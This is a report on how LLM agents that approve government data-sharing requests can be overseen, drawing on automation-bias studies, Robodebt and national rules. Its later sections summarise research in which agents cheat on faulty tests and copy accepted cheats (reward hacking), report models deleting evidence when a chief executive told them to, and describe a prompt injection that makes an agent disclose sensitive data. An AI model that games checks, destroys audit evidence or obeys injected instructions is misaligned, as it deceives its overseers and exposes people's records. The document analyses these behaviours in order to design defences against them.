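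The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly, and the caseworkers who saw the chatbot's suggestions averaged 70%, so the chatbot helped overall. But on the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, the control group scored 38%, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points. On the easy questions in this set, which at least three-quarters of the control group got right, accuracy fell by about two-thirds. These drops don't measure how often caseworkers accepted wrong suggestions, because a caseworker who ignored one could still choose another wrong answer. Still, many caseworkers evidently gave up correct answers that they would have found by themselves.

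The caseworkers also could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and this share did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. They also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct.

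An official with the file open might do better than these caseworkers, because the researchers asked them not to consult other tools and only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. More than a third of the participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers also get distracted on the job.

Other groups of reviewers have done better, though on different tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants received AI recommendations on an identification task. The estimated probability of following a wrong one was 18.2% for the general public and 8.3% for cadets at the US Military Academy. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and used the advice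 to correct a mistake in another 29. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the share of wrong advice they accepted must have been higher than 7%. Time pressure did not change how often they switched to a wrong judgment, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Colorado's labor department let researchers test a different arrangement, in which a model suggested what to ask and an official made the decision. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, gave eight unemployment adjudicators a system that read a claim and listed topics to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. It then drafted questions on the topics they chose. The adjudicators worked on old claims, using the system in alternate weeks, and the department's quality reviewers compared the questionnaires without knowing which had been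 produced with it.

All eight adjudicators called the system useful, but it did not measurably improve the average questionnaire, and the average time saved was four seconds, which could easily be chance. An agency that had only surveyed its staff would have concluded that the system worked. The exception was two adjudicators who said it often raised topics they would otherwise have missed. The quality reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with its help, which closed the gap between their previously weaker work and their colleagues'. This suggests that pointing out a missing fact helps the people most likely to overlook it, but two people are too few to settle much, and the trial did not measure how often anyone accepted a wrong output.

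In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), who worked with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could signal gaps in a case's progress but missed problems that took a social worker's judgment to recognize. These were the problems staff would have wanted help with.

### What makes reviewers more careful

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*. But the reviewer then does the whole task, so the agency saves little of the time it hoped to save.

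Showing reviewers the arguments for both sides may also help. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who read a language model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the errors when a correction took extra effort. If an official can approve a release with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the software encourages approval.

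General warnings to distrust the AI are less promising. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so a warning that lowers trust in all its answers loses some of the benefit of the correct ones. Gosciak and colleagues make the same objection to warnings and suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word, but they had not yet tested that suggestion.

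### Twenty-five seconds per request

If an agency receives 10,000 access requests a day, and ten officials each spend seven hours a day reviewing what its LLM agent proposes, they have about 25 seconds per request. The caseworkers in Los Angeles took a median of about 37 seconds per question with everything they needed on one screen, and wrong suggestions still misled them.

Reading a request, finding the sharing agreement and checking the case file might take ten minutes. At that speed, ten officials could handle 420 requests a day, and the agency would need nearly 240 officials to review them all. If it had bought the agent because it was short of staff, it would not hire that many. It would have to choose between having the ten officials glance at every request and having them review about 4% properly.

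To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose that 200 of the 10,000 requests fail a legal condition and that the agent will approve all 200 unless an official steps in. It classifies 100 of these as doubtful, along with 320 sound requests, and can escalate all 420. An official catches 20% of the bad requests by spending 25 seconds on each request reviewed, and 90% by spending ten minutes.

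| What the officials review | Time for each | Bad requests stopped, out of 200 | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 25 seconds | 40 | Most errors that only another document would reveal |
| The 420 requests the agent escalates | 10 minutes | 90 | Every bad request that the agent approved without doubts |
| A random 420 from all decisions | 10 minutes | About 8 | Most bad requests on any one day |

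Escalation looks best here, but its result depends on how well the agent recognizes its own uncertainty. In the Colorado benefits test, models noticed missing facts 15% of the time with a standard prompt and 89% of the time with the evidence-checklist method. If the agent noticed them as often, officials would stop 27 of the 200 bad requests with the standard prompt, or 160 with the checklist. Even with the checklist, the agent would never escalate a request because of a rule it had confidently misread. Wrongful refusals would also escape review whenever the agent was sure of them.

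The random sample stops few wrongful approvals by itself, but it can expose a mistake that the agent has not detected. If one misread rule leads to 100 wrongful approvals a day, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will be among the 420 decisions sampled on the first day. If the misreading affects only five requests a day, the chance is 19% on the first day and reaches 99% after about 20 working days, when the agency will already have released nearly a hundred people's records. The official must also recognize the error, but correcting the misreading then prevents every later error of that type.

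The agency could divide officials' time between reviewing up to 320 escalated requests and 100 random ones a day. The random sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one case of the more common misreading on the first day, and over a 99% chance within a week. Officials could also decide each of the 100 requests before seeing the agent's answer, which they could not do for 10,000. The sample has to include approvals because people rarely complain about wrongful ones.

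### Power, incentives and a record of refusals

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw what was wrong with Robodebt but had no power over its rules. In 2017 she raised her concerns within DHS, writing that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. Nobody acted on her warnings, and she retired in the middle of that year, The Canberra Times reported. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described the system as extremely rigid, with coded rules that stayed in place until someone changed them, according to iTnews. The commission recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs programs and that managers have a process for responding to staff feedback.

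Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls reliance on late review the "oversight fallacy". By the time a reviewer sees an output, other people have already chosen the system's goals, its data and the trade-offs it may make. Checking requests against a sharing agreement, for example, will not reveal that the agreement itself is unlawful. Santoro would put more of the effort into limits that an agency sets before it deploys a system. Late review is still useful because frontline staff are often the first to see how a rule affects people. They therefore need a way to suspend a whole type of request, not only the one they are reviewing.

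Incentives also favor approval, because nearly all complaints will come from requesters whom the reviewer has refused. Refusing a request may take longer than approving it, while other requests wait. FBI officials had the opposite worry, that audit fatigue was discouraging proper searches. Reviewers have little reason to be so cautious if nobody checks their approvals.

The FBI kept no record of the searches its deputy director refused. Even with such a record, a low refusal rate could mean either that the agent is accurate or that the official is inattentive. The random sample helps to show which. If careful checks find that 2% of the agent's approvals are wrong, but the ordinary reviewers refuse only 0.1% of them, the reviewers are missing most of the errors.

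### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies assign them. Second, by relying on that oversight anyway, the policies legitimize faulty or controversial systems. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and the vendor can say that its product only gives advice. The public gets a false sense of security, and a reviewer who had little chance of catching a mistake may be blamed for it.

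Green would shift the burden to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only after approval.

American practice offers some support for the charge of legitimization. When agencies dropped the "high-impact" label from AI uses whose output was not the principal basis for a decision, the presence of a human decision-maker became a reason to apply fewer safeguards.

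The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is more open to dispute. Many of the experiments behind it gave online workers tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a stranger would commit another crime. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks that matched their real jobs. Green himself notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the erroneous risk scores.

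Michigan's unemployment cases support both sides. The state reversed 85% of the fraud findings made by the computer alone, compared with 44% of those that had also gone to an investigator. If the two groups of cases were similar, which is uncertain, the investigators prevented many false accusations. But a person's involvement does not make a process that is wrong 44% of the time acceptable. The Los Angeles experiment also shows that professionals can be misled on questions close to their own field, at least when they have nothing else to consult.

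Green's first claim is therefore too broad, because some reviewers catch errors. His second is harder to rebut, because most agencies that promise a human in the loop have not measured what that person catches. His demand for evidence before deployment would apply especially to LLM agents, because their written reasons are more persuasive than a risk score.

### Where review has worked

In the more successful cases, the reviewer had a source of information outside the system under review. Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked with the employer. In Britain's child benefit pilot, staff checked payroll data before any payment stopped. Timing also mattered. The FBI's lawyers could refuse a batch of searches before anyone ran it, and auditors later found very few improper searches.

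An LLM agent can probably help a reviewer most by naming the missing fact. The label "high risk" gave Dutch officials nothing they could check. If the agent notes that the agreement requires an open case and the request gives no case number, the official knows what to look for and where, and can easily detect a mistake in the note. This is an inference from the Colorado studies, which concerned benefits claims, not records requests.

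A reviewer who relies on the agent's notes may stop looking for anything they leave out, which is known as an omission error in the older research on automation bias. Officials would still have to read some requests with the notes hidden, including requests in which the agent had found nothing wrong.

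## Oversight: which controls the evidence supports

Officials can carefully review only a small share of requests, so an agency has to decide what an LLM agent may do without their review and choose controls that limit the damage when the agent is wrong.

### Should an agent approve access at all?

The most restrictive position is that agents should never approve access to personal data, and Canada comes closest to it. The Government of Canada's 2026 *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* says that in many government contexts agents work best on tightly limited internal tasks, with "accountable public servants" making final decisions. An older rule, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, requires a human to make the final decision when the likely effects are serious and hard to reverse. Disclosure of personal data fits that description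 well because nobody can take it back.

This position slows decisions, and with too few reviewers it may not be followed in practice. It also makes decisions somewhat less consistent, since two officials may treat the same request differently. It can even reduce privacy somewhat, because an official who checks a request properly has to read about the person.

Others would let agents approve access within limits. Rojas, of the US Agriculture Department, wanted agents with minimal privileges to do the work and report back. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a separate reasoning component that would judge the requester's role, relationships and purpose, and could release only part of what was requested. In the paper's example, a senior manager who asks for a summary of a financial report gets the details, while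 a junior analyst gets an overview with client names masked. Partial release is attractive for government records because a benefits agency that requests a whole tax return may need only one figure from it. But the proposal comes from a position paper that includes no experiment.

*LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) compared a small language model, trained on synthetic requests, with three conventional methods. The model made the right access decision 98.5% of the time, while the conventional methods scored between 14.5% and 58.5%. The requests came from a homework system with seven rules, one of which was that only a student who wrote an assignment may submit it. A program determined the correct answers by applying those rules, so ordinary software containing the same rules would have scored 100%. At the model's error rate, an agency with 200,000 requests a year would get 3,000 wrong decisions.

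An agency can let agents approve requests within narrow limits, but if the limits are explicit enough for it to trust the agent, ordinary software can often apply them. An LLM agent is more useful for finding facts in letters and case files, which software can then check against the rules. This speeds up the agency's work, but one misreading can expose many people's records. The agent may also be less consistent than it seems, since rewording a request can change a model's answer.

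A third position is that agents should mainly check requests that people make. The FBI's Query Assistant, which rates proposed searches, is the closest example in practice. An agent that can only object cannot release anything, so its mistakes cause delay or false reassurance. The agency loses most of the labor savings, because officials still make every decision and must also answer the agent's objections. This approach also reduces privacy, because the agent needs to read many case files to check the facts. Officials may also become less careful if they assume the agent will catch their mistakes.

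The evidence best supports having AI agents check surveillance queries and bulk data sharing requests rather than approve them, because a wrong approval is hard to undo. Automatic approval is easier to defend for small, repetitive requests, such as confirming that someone receives a particular benefit, as long as ordinary software enforces the conditions.

### Controls before the release

The IRS released tens of thousands of addresses although ICE's requests lacked information that the law required. A fixed-rule gate, which is ordinary software that checks requests before an agent reads them, would have rejected those requests. It holds a table of which body may obtain which data, for what purpose, under which legal provision and until what date. The gate rejects any request that matches no entry or leaves a required field blank, however persuasive its wording.

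Research on agents supports enforcing access rules outside the model. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of work on agents and privacy, reports that even strong models handle conflicting permissions poorly. It describes several systems in which software checks each action against a policy and works even if the model misbehaves.

The table should also record whether the law lets software make the decision. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, says in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation.

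A gate can block unlawful data exchanges only if its table correctly records which exchanges are lawful. Someone at DHS would have entered Robodebt's data exchange as lawful. An agency could reduce this risk by requiring a signed legal opinion for each entry and suspending any entry with an unanswered written legal objection. The DSS legal advice of December 2014 could then have blocked the scheme, but only if DSS had entered it as an objection.

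Limiting access to a stated purpose addresses a different failure, the use of lawfully held data for something else. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a method, already used by organizations on large databases, in which software creates a separate, partly masked view of the data for each declared purpose. In the Dutch case, this method could have shown an applicant's nationality to an official checking lawful residence while hiding it from the system that selected risky applications.

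Software cannot tell whether a declared purpose is true. Several answers that each follow the rules may also together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Of the methods in the survey, only information-flow control covered both this problem and the gradual inference of facts over a session. It labels each piece of data, carries the label through every later step, and blocks the data from going anywhere the label forbids. But it cannot control how another agency uses a file unless that agency enforces the same labels.

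Limits on volume reduce the damage from systematic error. If the software misreads a rule in a way that would expose 50,000 people, a cap of 500 records per batch limits the exposure to 500, provided someone checks the first batch before the software releases a second. The software also has to add up related requests, or a requester could avoid the cap by splitting a large request into small ones. Even then, a cap doesn't protect a person who could be harmed by a single search.

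Before launch, an agency can test whether its agent notices missing facts by deleting them from complete past requests, as the Colorado researchers did with benefits cases. The agency should also resubmit refused requests in different words, and repeat all the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Tests can only cover gaps someone has thought of, and agencies would have to write most of the tests themselves. Lahjouji and Colaco found no standard test that covers all of an agent's data sources under a single privacy policy.

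### Controls that catch what gets through

In Rivasseau's experiment, many models deleted evidence when a chief executive told them to. An agency can prevent this by storing its audit log where the agent cannot change it. Canada's guide recommends this, along with logging each tool the agent used, when, and with what result, but recording the exact search terms only when oversight, security or program integrity requires it. That limit is sensible because a list of the people a government has looked up is itself sensitive, but an auditor investigating a surveillance query would nearly always need the terms. A log does not stop a bad release, and it helps afterwards only if somebody reads it, as the police license-plate searches showed.

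A named owner can read the agent's log and answer questions from outsiders. Ownership can lapse when people change jobs, so the Canadian guide tells departments to pause an agent when its ownership is unclear, and to pause, reassign or deactivate it when the owner leaves. The guide also recommends an off switch outside the agent. The owner needs the authority to use it.

Suspending the agent automatically at a preset error rate removes some of the temptation to keep it running. Suppose officials check 100 random decisions a day, and the software suspends the agent if four or more are wrong. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, it will be suspended by chance about once every 54 working days, which is tolerable. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance of suspension is 74% on the first day and 93% by the end of the second. At that rate, an agent that approved 10,000 requests a day would still make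 about 500 wrongful releases each day it ran.

The agency has to choose the error rate that will stop the agent beforehand, when it has less to lose by stopping. DHS's own comparison in 2014 cast doubt on averaged debts, but nothing obliged DHS to stop. Even with a limit set, reviewers who share the agent's misreading of the law will count its errors as correct decisions. An average can also hide a disastrous case, such as releasing the address of a woman in hiding from a violent partner, so some kinds of error should stop the agent the first time they occur.

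An outside auditor with the power to halt the system would be harder to ignore than Robodebt's critics were, since the Ombudsman could only recommend changes. A court can order a halt, as Kollar-Kotelly did with the tax records, but only after someone sues. An auditor could act without a lawsuit, and the agency would have to justify restarting the system.

There is little direct evidence for this control. The FBI's record shows that regular outside review can expose improper searches, but the case for a power to halt comes mainly from what happened without one. An auditor can also be misled, as the Ombudsman was, and a mistaken halt could delay payments to people who need them. The law would need to allow quick appeals and an exception for emergencies.

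### A second agent as checker

Using a second agent to check the first costs little, and the second agent can read every request. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives grounds for both optimism and concern. In its 17 experiments, 20,111 agents running six commercial models received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents were instructed not to cheat on the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

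Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an agent running the same model reviewed each submission. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. Reversing an acceptance afterwards also helped only partly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalized the cheat. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody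 had accepted the cheat, and 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Honest agents also had no way to pass, which put them under more pressure than an ordinary records request would. The closest equivalent in data access would be a group of agents that prepare requests and can see which earlier requests succeeded. If one of them invented a case number and the request went through, others might learn to do the same. Even telling agents what counts as success may be risky. When Vaid told agents that code passing the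 visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. A gate should therefore look up the case number in the case system, not just check that the field contains one.

The results also suggest that agents should not be able to read the audit log for examples, even of rejected requests, and that each request should probably go to a fresh agent. In Vaid's study, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

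The reviewer's success may not carry over to legal questions. Cheating code was fairly easy to spot because it typically named the specific test it was meant to pass, but a misread statute has no such marker. A checker that uses a different model and reads the source documents before it reads the first agent's reasons should do better, though Vaid did not test this. The checker should be able to block a release or send it to an official, but never to overrule the gate.

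### Canada's guide and directive

Canada's guide adds two principles to the government's existing advice on AI. The first, bounded autonomy, means setting explicit limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions, with read-only access as the default where possible. The second, recoverability, means people can pause or stop the agent and return the system to a safe state.

The guide illustrates them with two case studies. In the first, an agent drafts replies to the public and, during a surge of requests, begins closing cases that staff have not finished. The recommended design lets the agent draft replies but not send them or change a case's status, pauses it automatically if it triggers a closure, and lets staff reopen cases easily. In the guide's account, the agent still triggers closures, apparently because some permitted actions close a case as a side effect, but staff quickly detect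 and reverse them. The FBI had a similar problem with a filter that worked as a search but was not classified as one.

In the second case study, an agent that scans documents follows instructions hidden in one of them (prompt injection) and discloses sensitive information. The safer design treats everything the agent reads as untrusted, strips out links and scripts, limits the agent to a short list of actions, and turns off external sharing by default. If the agent behaves unusually, staff pause it before it sends anything out. This is the more useful model for data access because staff cannot retrieve a disclosed record, whereas they can reopen a closed case. The case studies include no figures or named departments, so they explain the intended design without showing how well it works.

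The directive has more force than the guide but covers fewer activities. It sorts automated decisions into four levels by their likely impact. In the version that took effect in 2023, a system may decide alone at the two lower levels, while a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The highest level also requires approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

The directive applies to administrative decisions, which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says it covers a system that matches data from several sources and shows an official the result, even if the official makes the decision. But the guide does not list approval of a request for records, and a department could argue that releasing data affects nobody until someone uses it. The directive does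 not cover the Canada Revenue Agency or national security systems. It also exempts software that merely automates calculations, which looks awkward after Robodebt, because a department convinced that averaging was simple arithmetic might have claimed the exemption. However, the directive does cover assessments of individual clients.

### Australia's unfinished reforms

The Robodebt commissioner recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the body would monitor how systems worked and whether they were fair, unbiased and usable, which is less than a power to halt them. In November 2023, the government agreed to consider both proposals and promised to develop the framework. It reported that outside lawyers had confirmed that two current exchanges of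 income data between the tax office and the welfare agency were legal.

Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing the framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on September 7 to create both the framework and the audit body. The government has promised safeguards before, so The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* goes too far in saying it has still made no commitment to them. But more than three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia has neither the legal framework nor the audit body.

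When a law is proposed, parliament will probably ask how much judgment it would leave to software. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, Senate committees already check whether a bill would let a system make discretionary decisions or apply fixed criteria to cases that need individual consideration.

A narrower duty begins on December 10, 2026, under amendments to the Privacy Act. Organizations covered by the act, including most federal agencies, will have to say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make certain decisions, or to do something substantially and directly related to making them. The duty applies if a decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It may cover some access approvals, but people will not learn from a general statement in a privacy policy that an agent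 has released their records.

### The EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classifies as high-risk to be designed so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. These duties are postponed to December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An agent that approved data sharing would probably be covered only if it also did something on that list, such as assessing people's eligibility for benefits.

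American guidance has a broader definition. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's memorandum to agencies, applies the "high-impact" label to AI behind decisions that significantly affect, among other things, a person's privacy. A system with human oversight can still be high-impact. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as tracking private vehicles over time in law enforcement. Approving access to records is not on the list, but it could still meet the general definition.

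Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, have someone outside the development team review its impact assessment, monitor it, train its operators and, when appropriate, offer people an appeal. They had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using a system that does not comply. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and small pilots are exempt if that officer approves them. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the required practices, so many surveillance queries would be exempt.

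The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found gaps in the budget office's guidance even where it applies. For *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026), it convened 12 experts, who identified ten privacy risks. The risks included using data for a new purpose and combining separate records to infer something private, both central to data sharing. The guidance did not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider. GAO also compared the guidance with ten challenges that agencies face in protecting privacy. The guidance addressed two, staff skills and the difficulty of expanding AI systems with privacy protections, but did not fully address the other eight. GAO recommended that the budget office update its guidance or help agencies share information. The office did not comment on the draft report.

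| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover an internal access approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's guide on agentic AI | Guidance | Yes, if an agent takes part |
| Canada's directive | Binding on about 97 institutions | Only if the approval affects someone's rights or interests, or supports a decision that does |
| Australia's automation framework | Not yet law | Unknown |
| Australia's privacy policy duty | Begins December 10 | Only if the effect on someone is significant |
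| EU AI Act oversight duties | Begin December 2027 | Probably not |
| US budget office memorandum | In force | Possibly, outside national security and intelligence |

### One request for 60,000 records

Suppose a housing department asks a tax office for the names, addresses, yearly incomes and nationalities of 60,000 tenants, to check whether they qualify for rent support. The law allows the tax office to disclose the addresses and incomes of current claimants. The agreement between the two bodies expired last month, and 10% of the tenants no longer claim rent support. Eligibility depends on monthly income, but the department does not explain how it will work that out from yearly figures. In the table, the housing department fixes each problem and the request moves on to the next control.

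| Step | Control | Problem it finds | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed-rule gate | The agreement has expired | The software rejects the request until the two bodies renew it |
| 2 | Access bound to purpose | Nationality is not needed to check income | The software leaves that column out |
| 3 | Agent tested on missing facts | Nothing explains how yearly income will show monthly income | The agent asks the department to explain |
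| 4 | Second agent | The explanation cites a clause that is not in the new agreement | The agent sends the request to an official |
| 5 | Volume limit | The request exceeds 500 records | The software prepares one batch and holds it |
| 6 | Preset error rate | An official checks 50 of the 500 and finds five former claimants | The software stops the request |
| 7 | Named owner | The list was out of date | The owner requires a new list and signs the release |
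| 8 | Log and outside audit | Months later, an auditor finds that the department gave the addresses to the police | The auditor halts further transfers |

The check in step 6 is very likely to work. If 10% of the people on the list no longer claim, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Without the check, the tax office would have wrongly released about 6,000 people's records. Only steps 3 and 4 use a language model, and an official with a checklist could do both for a single request of this size.

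A false answer in step 3 would be the hardest problem to catch. The housing department could promise to ask tenants for payslips before reducing anyone's support, and then average their yearly incomes instead. Its request would be complete and its stated purpose lawful, so the request could pass every check at the tax office. An auditor would have to examine the housing department's calculations to discover the averaging. If the auditor had authority only over the tax office, it could stop the next transfer, but the housing department would already have the incomes of the tenants on the corrected list.
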